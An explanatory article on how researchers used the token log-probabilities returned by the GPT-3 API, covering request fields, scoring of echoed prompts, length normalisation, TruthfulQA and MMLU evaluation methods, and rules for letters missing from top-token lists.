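# Research uses of the token log-probabilities returned by the GPT-3 API

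## What the GPT-3 API returned with each token

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, called a token. OpenAI introduced it in 2020 and gave outsiders access through an API, which let their programs send a text to OpenAI's servers over the internet and receive a continuation. On request, the servers also returned numbers showing the probability the model had assigned to each token in the text and to a few alternatives. Researchers used these numbers to score answers to multiple-choice questions, correct for a bias towards one answer regardless of the question, check whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and measure how predictable a text was.

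Researchers had to work from the returned numbers because OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, the learned values that determine what the network computes. According to the instructions for *few shot learning*, a research codebase for models of this type, running the code with GPT-3 requires a key from OpenAI, while GPT-2, its predecessor, comes from a public library of models. Anyone who ran GPT-2 on their own machine could see the probability of every possible next token, but GPT-3 users saw only what OpenAI's servers returned.

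The name "GPT-3" also referred to a family of models, which the API offered as ada, babbage, curie and davinci. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares model answers with public opinion polls, lists ada at 350 million weights and davinci at 175 billion, but warns that providers often did not disclose such details clearly.

### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

GPT-3 works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The space before a word is usually part of the word's token, so " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens with different probabilities.

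For each position in a text the network computes one number per vocabulary entry, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Writing z for a logit and p for a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of that result:

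log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent, and their log-probabilities would be −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, here 2.41. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022), a paper on judgements of fairness by people and by GPT-3, treats the logits as log-probabilities, which is slightly imprecise because the constant changes from one position to the next. The API returned log-probabilities, so a user could recover the difference between two tokens' logits at one position but not the logits themselves.

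Raising e to the log-probability gives the probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means about 50 percent, −2.30 about 10 percent and −4.61 about 1 percent. OpenAI's content filter, a model that labelled text 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe), relied on log-probabilities. In *Content-Filter JS code*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users translated the documented filter code into JavaScript. Their versions accept the label 2 only if its log-probability is at least −0.355, or about 70 percent. Below that, they take whichever of 0 and 1 is more likely.

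In another forum post, *Irrelevant Top Log Probabilities in openai.Completions*, Dilip asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, a yes-or-no question and requested the two most likely tokens at each position. One list contained " Yes" at −0.0038 (99.6 percent) and "Yes" at −6.20 (0.2 percent). Dilip had also hoped to see the probability of "No", but two spellings of the same answer took both places. The two entries add up to 99.8 percent, and the remaining 0.2 percent, the missing mass, belonged to the rest of the vocabulary.

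The post's other list held " No" at −0.67 (51 percent) and a line break at −1.20 (30 percent), which leaves 19 percent for tokens not listed. This list probably came from the second position of the same response, since the request allowed two tokens. If so, the 51 percent was the probability of " No" coming after " Yes", not the probability that the answer was no, because GPT-3 conditions each distribution on all the preceding text, including the tokens it has just generated.

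One reply advised Dilip to remove the duplicate by ending the prompt with a space. Research code from 2021 instead removed the final space from every prompt, with a comment that prompts for GPT models should not end with one. Such choices changed which tokens appeared in the list.

### One request, field by field

In the GPT-3 period a user addressed each request to an engine by name, as OpenAI's specification of the API from that time shows with davinci as its example. The name later moved into a field called "model". Four other fields matter for log-probabilities:

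- "prompt" held the text to continue.
- "max_tokens" capped the number of new tokens, at 16 unless the user changed it. Prompt and new tokens together had to fit the model's context length, which for most of the models was 2,048 tokens.
- "logprobs" set how many of the likeliest tokens the API should list at each position. Users who left it empty got text and no probabilities.
- "echo", when true, made the API return the prompt along with the completion.

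The response contained the generated text and an object, also named "logprobs", with four parallel arrays. OpenAI's current API reference page, *Create completion*, still lists them. "tokens" holds the text split into tokens, and "token_logprobs" holds the log-probability of each token. "top_logprobs" holds a small dictionary for each position, with the most likely tokens and their log-probabilities. "text_offset" gives the character at which each token starts.

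In January 2022 a developer sent davinci the prompt "Hello, my name is" with max_tokens at 10, logprobs at 1 and echo on. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, stood at 0, so that the API took the likeliest token every time. The model continued: "John. I am a recovering alcoholic. I have". The first six positions of the response, with the probabilities worked out, look like this:

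| Token | Value in token_logprobs | As a probability | Entry in top_logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | null | none | null |
| "," | −1.700 | 18.3% | "," at −1.700 |
| " my" | −3.099 | 4.5% | " I" at −2.439 |
| " name" | −0.333 | 71.6% | " name" at −0.333 |
| " is" | −0.057 | 94.5% | " is" at −0.057 |
| " John" | −4.105 | 1.6% | " John" at −4.105 |

The row for " my" shows the two kinds of number that the API returned. The first kind is in the top-token list, which covers the most likely tokens at a position. The list's length depends on the request and on OpenAI's limit. Here the developer asked for a list of one, so the only entry is " I", the most likely token after "Hello,", at 8.7 percent. The second kind is the chosen-token log-probability, which the API returned for the token that was in the text, however unlikely. The developer's text had " my" after "Hello,", so the response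 includes a value for " my" even though it is not in the list.

OpenAI's reference allows for this overlap. A request for the five most likely tokens may return up to "logprobs+1 elements", with the sixth appearing when the API has sampled a token outside the top five. OpenAI's web interface for GPT-3 probably followed the same rule. According to *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor*, it displayed the top five or six values and their sum, which was typically between 80 and 100 percent. In the echoed prompt above, however, the extra number appears only in token_logprobs, and the dictionary for " my" still has one entry, so code that looked for the supplied token in top_logprobs would have missed it.

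The top-ranked token can still have a low probability. In the table, " John" was the most likely continuation of "Hello, my name is", but its probability was only 1.6 percent because the probability was spread across many possible names. The returned values came from the model's own distribution, before the temperature setting sharpened it. At temperature 0 the API always picked the top token, so if the values had described the sampling procedure, " John" would have had a probability of 100 percent.

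The values also varied slightly between requests. The developer sent the same request again with echo off and got −4.1048 for " John" instead of the first response's −4.1053. The largest gap among the ten generated tokens was at " recovering", whose probability went from 3.99 to 3.93 percent. The weights do not change between requests, and rounding in the servers' arithmetic is a likely cause. Differences of this size matter only when two candidates are almost tied.

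### Scoring a text without generating one

OpenAI's API reference, in a copy printed on 17 January 2023, describes the echo parameter only as "Echo back the prompt in addition to the completion". But if a user also requested log-probabilities, the response included them for the prompt's tokens, as the table shows. The API also accepted a max_tokens of 0, which stopped the model from adding any text. With these settings combined, a user could submit a finished text and get the log-probability of each token after the first.

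Research code from 2021 used this combination to find the probability of a particular answer token. It attached the answer to the prompt, requested zero new tokens with echo on, and read the last entry of token_logprobs. With GPT-2 on a local machine, one pass over a prompt gave the probabilities of all the candidates. With GPT-3, the code needed a separate prompt for each candidate and sent them in batches of 20 by default. Unlike the top-token list, this method gave an exact log-probability for any token the user wrote into the prompt, even one ranked ten-thousandth at its position.

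The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so their log-probabilities can be added. In the January 2022 example, the log-probabilities of the prompt's four scored tokens sum to −5.19. Davinci therefore gave ", my name is" a probability of e^−5.19 after "Hello", which is 0.0056, or roughly one in 180. Software libraries later automated this calculation for use on many texts. The Python library cappr, for example, has a function that takes prompts and candidate completions and returns the log-probability of each completion token, conditional on the prompt and the preceding completion tokens.

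"Hello" has no score because GPT-3 assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Nothing came before "Hello", and the API did not add a start-of-text token. To get a score for the first word, a user could have started the text with the marker that separated documents in GPT-3's training data. The marker would then have had no score. One missing score hardly matters in a long text, but a one-token answer sent on its own would have received no score.

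All of this held while the option worked. OpenAI later withdrew the scoring of echoed prompts and shut down the original GPT-3 models.

### How the list came to stop at five

In the printed copy of January 2023, the maximum value of logprobs is five, and users who need more can contact OpenAI and describe their use case. Willison's *LLM 0.11* describes up to five alternatives per token for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, then a new completion model. The current reference page still has a maximum of five, but it no longer lists the original davinci or a way to request more.

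Some academic users got longer lists. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (2022) tested how GPT-3's answers to arithmetic word problems shifted when the numbers or the wording changed. Its appendix gives OpenAI's limit as five and adds that OpenAI raised it to 100 for the main experiments. The researchers needed the probability of the correct number, which was missing from the lists of 100 in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For one chart they had only the top five, and they entered a probability of zero whenever the correct number did not appear. With the models they ran on their own hardware, they could compare all the numbers from 0 to 300 directly.

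The March 2023 appendix to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* is harder to interpret. It gives OpenAI's limit as 100 and that of AI21 Labs, a rival provider, as 10, as if these were the standard limits. The next lines have "100 or 64", so one of the figures is a mistake. Two months earlier, OpenAI's public documentation had given the maximum as five. The most likely explanation is that this team also had a raised limit and did not mention it.

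The evidence for earlier years is thinner. The content-filter code on the developer forum requests ten log-probabilities, twice the later maximum, and the person who first posted it had tested it and reported that it seemed to work. A copy by aliyeysides, in *OpenAI JS content filter*, was last active on 29 April 2022. But the code sends its request to the filter's own engine, which may have had its own rules, so it doesn't show how many log-probabilities a davinci user could get. The research code from 2021 keeps up to 100 candidates from each list, but the script runs GPT-2 by default, where no cap applied, so the figure may not reflect a cap on GPT-3.

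The public maximum was therefore five by January 2023 at the latest, though at least one research group had 100 by arrangement. These documents don't show when the limit was introduced, so it is unclear whether ordinary users had longer lists in 2020 or 2021. Comparisons of GPT-3 results across papers need to account for each team's cap, because a team with a lower cap may have set to zero a probability that another team measured.

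Providers still differ in whether they return log-probabilities and how many. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and got log-probabilities from 164 of them, or 23 percent. Azure and Fireworks AI returned five per position, xAI returned eight, and the others returned 20. OpenAI's newer models have at times offered less than GPT-3 did. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of the GPT-5.4 series reports getting a log-probability for the sampled token but an empty list of alternatives.

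### What each number makes computable

A researcher can use the top-token list from a single request to see which token is most probable at a given position, how much more probable it is than the second, and how the probability divides among a few one-token answers such as "A", "B", "C" and "D", if all of them are on the list. If a token is not on the list, the researcher gets only an upper bound on its probability.

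Researchers can use the chosen-token log-probabilities to score a particular text of any length. Summing them over the tokens of a written-out answer gives the log-probability of that answer given the question, and averaging them over a document lets researchers calculate its perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable a text is to a model. The limit of five alternatives did not affect these calculations, which use only the chosen tokens, but the researcher needs to have the text before sending the request.

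## Scoring written-out answers by their token probabilities

A multiple-choice test supplies the text of every possible answer. String scoring appends each option to the question in turn, combines the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer. The prompt doesn't list the options, so the text used to score "iron" doesn't include "basalt" or "quartz".

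*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, traces the method to OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-3. Choosing a letter from a list is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text, and GPT-3 did much better when the continuation was the text of the answer. Its example is a school science question about the main material of Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

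### From an option to a score

With the GPT-3 API, a researcher could score that question as follows:

1. Write the question and "Answer:", then attach one option with a space in front of it, as in "Answer: iron".
2. Send the whole text with echo on, log-probabilities requested and no new tokens allowed.
3. Use the token offsets in the response to find the answer's first token, which starts where "Answer:" ends.
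4. Add the chosen-token log-probabilities from that token to the end.
5. Do the same for the other three options and pick the highest sum.

If q is the question and a_1 to a_m are the tokens of the answer, the summed score is

S(a | q) = Σ_{i=1}^{m} log p(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_{i−1})

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for a model run on the researcher's own machine, where the program looks up each answer token's log-probability in the full distribution. With the API, OpenAI's servers did that lookup. The sum excludes the question's tokens, which would add the same amount to every option and so not change the ranking, but would distort any average.

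Echo returned a log-probability for every token of the answer, so this method does not use the top-token list. Without echo, a researcher could score all the options only if every token of every option ranked among the top five at its position, which would be true of few wrong answers.

### Sum or average

A token's log-probability is never above 0, so each further token lowers the sum or at best leaves it unchanged. Long answers therefore start at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which in its simplest form divides the sum by the number of tokens:

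S_avg(a | q) = S(a | q) / m

The choice can reverse the result. Here are two answers to "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?", with invented log-probabilities:

| Answer | Log-probability of each token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| " frost" | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| " the loss of green pigment" | −1.1, −2.4, −0.1, −1.3, −0.6 | −5.5 | −1.1 |

The answer " frost" has the higher summed log-probability, since its probability is 5.0 percent and the longer answer's is 0.4 percent. The longer answer has the higher average, though, because the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 33 percent.

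Averaging happens to pick the right answer here, but it has its own bias toward answers with extra words that are easy to predict. Adding " in the leaf" to the longer answer, at −0.3 for each of the three tokens, lowers the sum to −6.4 but raises the average to −0.8. Unlike the average, the sum also has a direct interpretation as the log-probability that the model, sampling from its own distribution, would continue the question with exactly these tokens.

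Some researchers divide an answer's total log-probability by its number of characters or bytes instead of tokens. Token counts depend on the tokeniser, which may split a rare word into four pieces and keep a common one whole, whereas a character count is the same for every model. Gu and colleagues attribute division by characters to Meta's evaluations of its Llama models and to the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing library maintained by Biderman and colleagues.

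### How OpenAI scored GPT-3

Outsiders who used echo were repeating the method of OpenAI's researchers, who had the weights and did not need the API. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) built each prompt from solved examples followed by one unsolved case, and compared the likelihood of each possible completion. They used from zero examples to as many as the model's context could hold, which was typically 10 to 100. For tasks with two classes, they gave the labels meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and treated the task as multiple choice.

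On most tasks they compared the likelihood per token. They made an exception for three datasets: ARC (school science questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and RACE (reading comprehension from English exams). There they divided the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, either "Answer: " or "A: ":

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer: ")

In logarithms, this division is a subtraction. One ARC item asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together. The choices are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion. If "wet palms" is a more common phrase than "dry palms", it will tend to score well after any question, and the division removes that advantage. A later method, PMI_DC, develops the same idea.

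Brown and colleagues justified the exception on the grounds that the division raised scores on the development set, a portion of labelled questions reserved for such decisions. This is ordinary practice, but it means that even a "zero-shot" score on these datasets, with no examples in the prompt, depended partly on labelled data. For the remaining tasks, according to Biderman and colleagues, the GPT-3 evaluation alternated between per-token and unnormalised scores, so anyone repeating it has to check which was used for each dataset.

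For the Winograd-style tasks, which ask what a word in a sentence refers to, the GPT-3 team kept the ending fixed and varied the text before it. One item says that Johnny prefers fruits to vegetables on his new diet "because the fruits" or "because the vegetables", and the program scores the ending "are saccharine" after each. Both scores cover the same tokens, so neither needs a correction for length.

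On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, GPT-3 scored 78.9 percent with no examples and 79.3 percent with several. People score 95.6 percent, and the best model with task-specific training scored 85.6 percent. Examples helped more on StoryCloze, which asks for the best ending to a five-sentence story. GPT-3 scored 83.2 percent there with no examples and 87.7 percent with 70.

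### TruthfulQA: scoring falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) applied string scoring to a safety question, whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood on the text the model learned from. Log-probabilities suit that definition because training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text.

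In their main task GPT-3 wrote an answer and a person judged it. The multiple-choice version used the same questions, each with a set of true and a set of false reference answers. Lin and colleagues computed the likelihood of every reference answer separately, after a standard question-answering prompt and the question, and then took the true answers' share of the total:

truthfulness = Σ_{true answers} P(a | q) / Σ_{all answers} P(a | q)

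Suppose two true answers have summed log-probabilities of −8 and −10 and one false answer has −7. The true answers' share of the total probability is 29 percent. If the benchmark also includes a paraphrase of the false answer at −7.5, the share drops to 21 percent although the model is the same, so the score depends partly on how many versions of each answer the benchmark includes. A second version of the score, MC1, avoids this by pairing one true answer with four or five false ones and checking whether the true one has the highest log-probability.

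Neither version needed the top-token list, but the automatic grader that Lin and colleagues trained for the written answers did. The grader was a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, and its score was the probability of the token "yes". In one check, "yes" was missing from the list for about 40 percent of the examples, so their scores became zero.

The results ran against the usual pattern in which larger models do better. The figures for written answers, as judged by people, were:

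| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Part of the small models' lead came from empty answers, because "no comment" counted as true. The last column, which excludes such answers, shows no steady decline. The multiple-choice task uses string scores, which involve no human grading or generated text, and larger models still did worse than smaller ones. Most models scored below chance, and none was significantly above it. Lin and colleagues report that in GPT-Neo/J, an openly available family similar to GPT-3, the model with 6 billion weights was 12 percent less truthful than the one with 125 million.

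TruthfulQA's question selection also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers tested draft questions on that model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. On these untested questions, the average truth scores for written answers were 0.378, 0.316, 0.258 and 0.284, from the smallest model to the largest. Scores still fell across the three smaller models, but they rose slightly for the largest. GPT-Neo/J showed a similar trend even though the questions weren't filtered against it, so the broader finding that larger models tend to be less truthful is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the filtering.

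Other groups soon ran the multiple-choice version on their own models because it was automatic and inexpensive to run. Scores rose with size again, though slowly, among the largest models from Anthropic and DeepMind and in OpenAI's InstructGPT. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that by January 2025 the inverse trend had ended even for models with no training beyond text prediction.

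That update addressed a criticism of the benchmark. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. It discarded any option that implied another, since both would then be true and only one answer could be correct. It also favoured the odd one out. For example, if three options say in different words that you will drown, the fourth is probably right.

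These tricks only work if the model sees all the options. They could distort results when the whole list is printed in the prompt, which had become common, but not the original string scores, where each option is scored separately. Lin, Chua and Evans still built a new version with one true and one false answer per question, and found that nearly all models did better on it than on the old one. They took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This evidence is weak, because guessing is right 50 percent of the time with two options and at most 20 percent with five or six. They also found that models performed very similarly on the two versions, which is more reassuring about past rankings.

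The two-answer version has a flaw that could also affect string scores. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25 percent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones. A classifier that used six such surface features, including word count and hedging, identified true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy without being given the question. A model that tends to give "No" a high probability after any question would score higher because of the same pattern. When the researchers cut the set from 790 pairs to 476, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2 percent, but the ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.915). The flaw therefore casts more doubt on the models' absolute scores than on their ranking.

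### Where the scores go wrong

Step 3 of the procedure assumes that a token starts exactly where the answer does, but Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenisers don't guarantee this. Suppose the question part ends with a space, "Answer: ", and the option is "iron". The API tokenised the whole text at once, so the last token is " iron", which includes the space and so starts one character before the answer. A program that adds only the log-probabilities of tokens starting at or after the boundary has nothing to add, so it gives "iron" a score of 0. That is the highest score possible, so "iron" ranks above every option that still has a token to count. A longer option would lose only its first token, and the program would report no error.

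On a local machine, the same space causes a different fault if the code tokenises the question and the answer separately. The result is a lone space followed by "iron", a sequence that is rare in the training data and to which the model may assign a low probability. The Evaluation Harness handles both cases by moving a trailing space from the prompt to the front of the answer. The generic prompts in the GPT-3 paper, "Answer: " and "A: ", end in a space as printed, so anyone copying them has to move it too.

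Sending a separate text for each option also made the method expensive. For a question with four options and 1,500 tokens of solved examples, researchers paid for more than 6,000 tokens to get perhaps a dozen useful log-probabilities. The MC1 version of TruthfulQA has five or six options for each of its 817 questions, so it required scoring between 4,000 and 5,000 texts. Dividing by the answer's probability after a generic prompt added another short text per option.

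In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) criticise the method for its expense and its reliance on normalisation. Their more basic objection is that the score mixes how likely a string is as text with how good it is as an answer. Some options, such as "None of the above", also make no sense without the others, which the prompt doesn't contain. Gu and colleagues regard this as an absolute limit of the method.

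How much the normalisation matters can be seen in the published scores that Gu and colleagues collected for ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Two sources tested the same open models by string scoring with no solved examples. One divided by characters and the other by the answer's probability after a generic prompt:

| Model | Divided by characters | Divided by generic-prompt probability |
|---|---|---|
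| MPT-7B | 42.6% | 46.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 42.4% | 47.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 45.9% | 48.5% |

Every score rises, and MPT-7B and Falcon-7B change places. The divisor may not explain the whole gap, because the sources may also have differed in other details, such as the wording of the prompt. Gu and colleagues found across 15 models that the best rule depended on the dataset.

### Where string scoring remains in use

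String scoring still works best for models that are small or early in their training. In Biderman and colleagues' tests on ARC-Challenge, the open model GPT-NeoX-20B got 38.0 percent by string scoring but only 26.6 percent, close to chance, when it had to pick a letter from a printed list. Mixtral-8x7B, a much stronger model, got 56.7 percent by string scoring and 81.3 percent by letter. String scoring can therefore detect knowledge in a weak model that the letter format misses, but it can badly underrate a strong model.

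In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view after testing 26 models, each with 2 billion weights, on 80 tasks in four languages throughout training. They looked for test designs whose scores rose steadily, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. For the small models they recommend string scoring, and they prefer to record the probability of the correct answer, which can rise for a long time before that answer becomes the most probable option and accuracy changes. For larger models, letter scoring and plain accuracy became competitive. In one comparison of six Norwegian models, two designs that differed in answer format, normalisation and several other choices ranked the models in largely opposite orders.

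Evaluation software still supports the method. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* covers benchmarks including HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, and recommends the approach for models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. The German AI company Aleph Alpha's *Source code for eval_framework.tasks.benchmarks.truthfulqa* still includes both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA with likelihood-based scores. NVIDIA's instructions also list requirements that explain why the method has become less common elsewhere. The server must offer text completion rather than chat, and must return log-probabilities with the echoed prompt. OpenAI no longer returns log-probabilities for echoed prompts, and Biderman and colleagues note that many popular APIs withhold log-probabilities or restrict them heavily. Researchers who test those models have to grade the answers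 they write instead. Grading written answers is also better for testing a model that works through a problem before answering, because string scoring places the answer directly after the question and omits the working.

Generated answers may be preferable even where log-probabilities are available. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks using the options alone. It proposes giving a model the question without options and having a second model check its written answer against a reference. This method agreed with human grading better than multiple choice did, and it changed the ranking of several models. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber prefer repairing multiple-choice tests with methods from educational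 testing to abandoning them. Free text is also hard to grade, because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing and, as Biderman and colleagues point out, the best tools for recognising this are themselves language models.

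## Reading an answer letter from the list of likely tokens

Researchers can also print all the options in the prompt, as a school exam does, and have the model name one. Letter scoring takes the answer from the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D as the next token. For the question about Earth's core, the prompt could look like this:

```
Question: What is the main material of Earth's core?
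A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

The researcher requests one new token with "logprobs" at 5, looks for " A", " B", " C" and " D" in the top-token list, and takes the most probable of them as the model's answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle this format, writes the rule for a prompt x as

ŷ = argmax_{L ∈ {A, B, C, D}} p(L | x)

Researchers who also want a measure of confidence often divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. As *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) explains, this removes the probability the model gives to spaces, punctuation and the opening words of an explanation. That audit includes questions with ten options, A to J, so a list of five tokens can show at most half of the letters.

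Letter scoring needs one request per question, while scoring each option separately needs one or two per option. A four-option question with 1,500 tokens of solved examples therefore uses a little over 1,500 tokens instead of more than 6,000, although printing the options makes each example somewhat longer. Letter scoring also needs no length normalisation, because every label is a single token.

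### GPT-3's results on MMLU

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used letter scoring to test GPT-3 on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test, known as MMLU, has 15,908 four-option questions, which students collected by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Five questions per subject serve as solved examples, 1,543 are for tuning, and the remaining 14,080 are for testing, with at least 100 in each subject.

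Each prompt began "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the name of the subject. Up to five solved examples came next, then the test question and "Answer:". The researchers sent these prompts to the four GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API and took the most probable letter as the prediction. With solved examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

| Model | Humanities | Social science | STEM | Other | Average |
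|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 24.4% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 25.9% |
| babbage | 26.1% | 21.6% | 25.6% | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| curie | 27.1% | 25.6% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| davinci | 40.8% | 50.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% | 43.9% |

Only davinci did clearly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. It scored about 37.7 percent without solved examples. Hendrycks and colleagues list the three smaller models at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion weights, but *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* lists ada at 350 million, so any curve of accuracy against size is uncertain at its lower end.

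Davinci's accuracy ranged from 69 percent in US foreign policy to 26 percent in college chemistry. It did better in college medicine (47.4 percent) than in elementary mathematics (29.9 percent), and nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or mathematical. Small gaps between subjects mean little, because the accuracy of a model that guesses on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. The letter probabilities also gave the model's confidence in each answer, and in some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 points.

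### One test, three scoring programs

An MMLU score depends on how the evaluation code reads the answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated why Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on a public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Meta had adapted the code that Hendrycks and colleagues released, which compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a testing system from Stanford, had the model generate an answer and checked whether it was the right letter. The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, which at the time listed the options in the prompt but scored each letter together with the full text of its answer.

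| Model | Letter probabilities | Generated letter | Letter plus answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The two letter-based programs give nearly the same results. Scoring the answer text along with the letter puts Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B and raises GPT-NeoX-20B above chance. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may explain part of the gaps. The Harness's maintainers and contributors later changed its MMLU code to match the original. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, still found that model developers often used inconsistent methods to produce their published MMLU scores. They set up a leaderboard with standard prompts and public records of every prediction.

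Comparing only the four letters can credit a model with an answer it would not have written. In a biology example from Hugging Face, the right letter is the most likely of the four, but the most likely token overall is "Zygote". The original code marks this answer right, while a program that reads the generated text marks it wrong. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that the combined probability of all four letters was often extremely low for the open models it tested, and questions whether such models understand the task at all. Solved examples in the prompt reduce the problem by showing the model that a letter should come next. A researcher with the list of top tokens can check for the problem by adding up the letters' probabilities.

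### When a letter is missing from the list

Suppose a request for the top five tokens returns this list:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " A" | 0.42 |
| " B" | 0.31 |
| " The" | 0.08 |
| " C" | 0.06 |
| line break | 0.04 |

The token " D" is not among the five listed. Their probabilities add up to 0.91, so D can have at most 0.09. The ranking lowers that limit to 0.04, because a token with a higher probability would have been listed instead of the line break. A is therefore the model's answer, whatever the exact probability of D.

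The limit also narrows down A's share of the four letters' total. A, B and C add up to 0.79, so with d for D's unknown probability,

share of A = 0.42 / (0.79 + d)

The share is 0.532 if d is 0 and 0.506 if d is 0.04. An accuracy score doesn't depend on where the share falls in this range. Whenever at least one answer letter is on the list, the most probable letter listed is also the most probable of all four, apart from ties.

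A program needs some number for D, however, and a careless choice can do more damage than the cap itself:

| Value entered for D | As a probability | Answer | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero probability | 0 | A | 0.532 |
| Log-probability of −100 | about 4 × 10^−44 | A | 0.532 |
| Smallest listed probability | 0.04 | A | 0.506 |
| All of the missing mass | 0.09 | A | 0.477 |
| Log-probability of −1 | 0.37 | A | 0.363 |
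| Log-probability of 0 | 1 | D | 0.235 |

The last row shows the effect of entering 0 for D to mean "no probability", an easy programming mistake. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, so D wins on every question where it is absent from the list. Entering −1 doesn't change the answer, but it puts D ahead of B, which is impossible given the list. Even assigning D all the probability missing from the list pushes A's share below the possible range.

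A value of −100 is safe for choosing the answer, but it can distort log loss, a common score for probabilistic predictions. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the share that the model gave to the correct option. If D is correct, the list implies a loss of at least 3.0, and the true loss might be well above that, but the substitute gives 99.8 only because the programmer chose −100. In a test of 100 questions, that one item adds about 1.0 to the average loss, whereas a model that gives every option 25 percent has an average loss of only 1.39.

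If none of the letters is on the list, all four get the same substitute value and tie. Many programs break ties by taking the first item, so they would record "A" and create a bias toward it that the model may not have.

Research groups have chosen different rules:

- *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* gives an absent option the missing mass or the smallest listed probability, whichever is lower. This is the highest value the option could have.
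- *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which compares models' survey answers across countries, divides the missing mass equally among the absent options, subject to a cap. If it finds no usable option at all, it treats every option as equally likely.
- *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reads quality scores for academic work from the top five tokens and sets absent scores to zero.

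The rule in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* can assign too much probability when several options are absent from the list. If the listed probabilities leave 0.02 unassigned and the smallest of them is 0.03, the rule gives two absent letters 0.02 each, or 0.04 in total. Splitting the 0.02 equally avoids this, but the split is a guess, since one of the letters might have nearly all of it.

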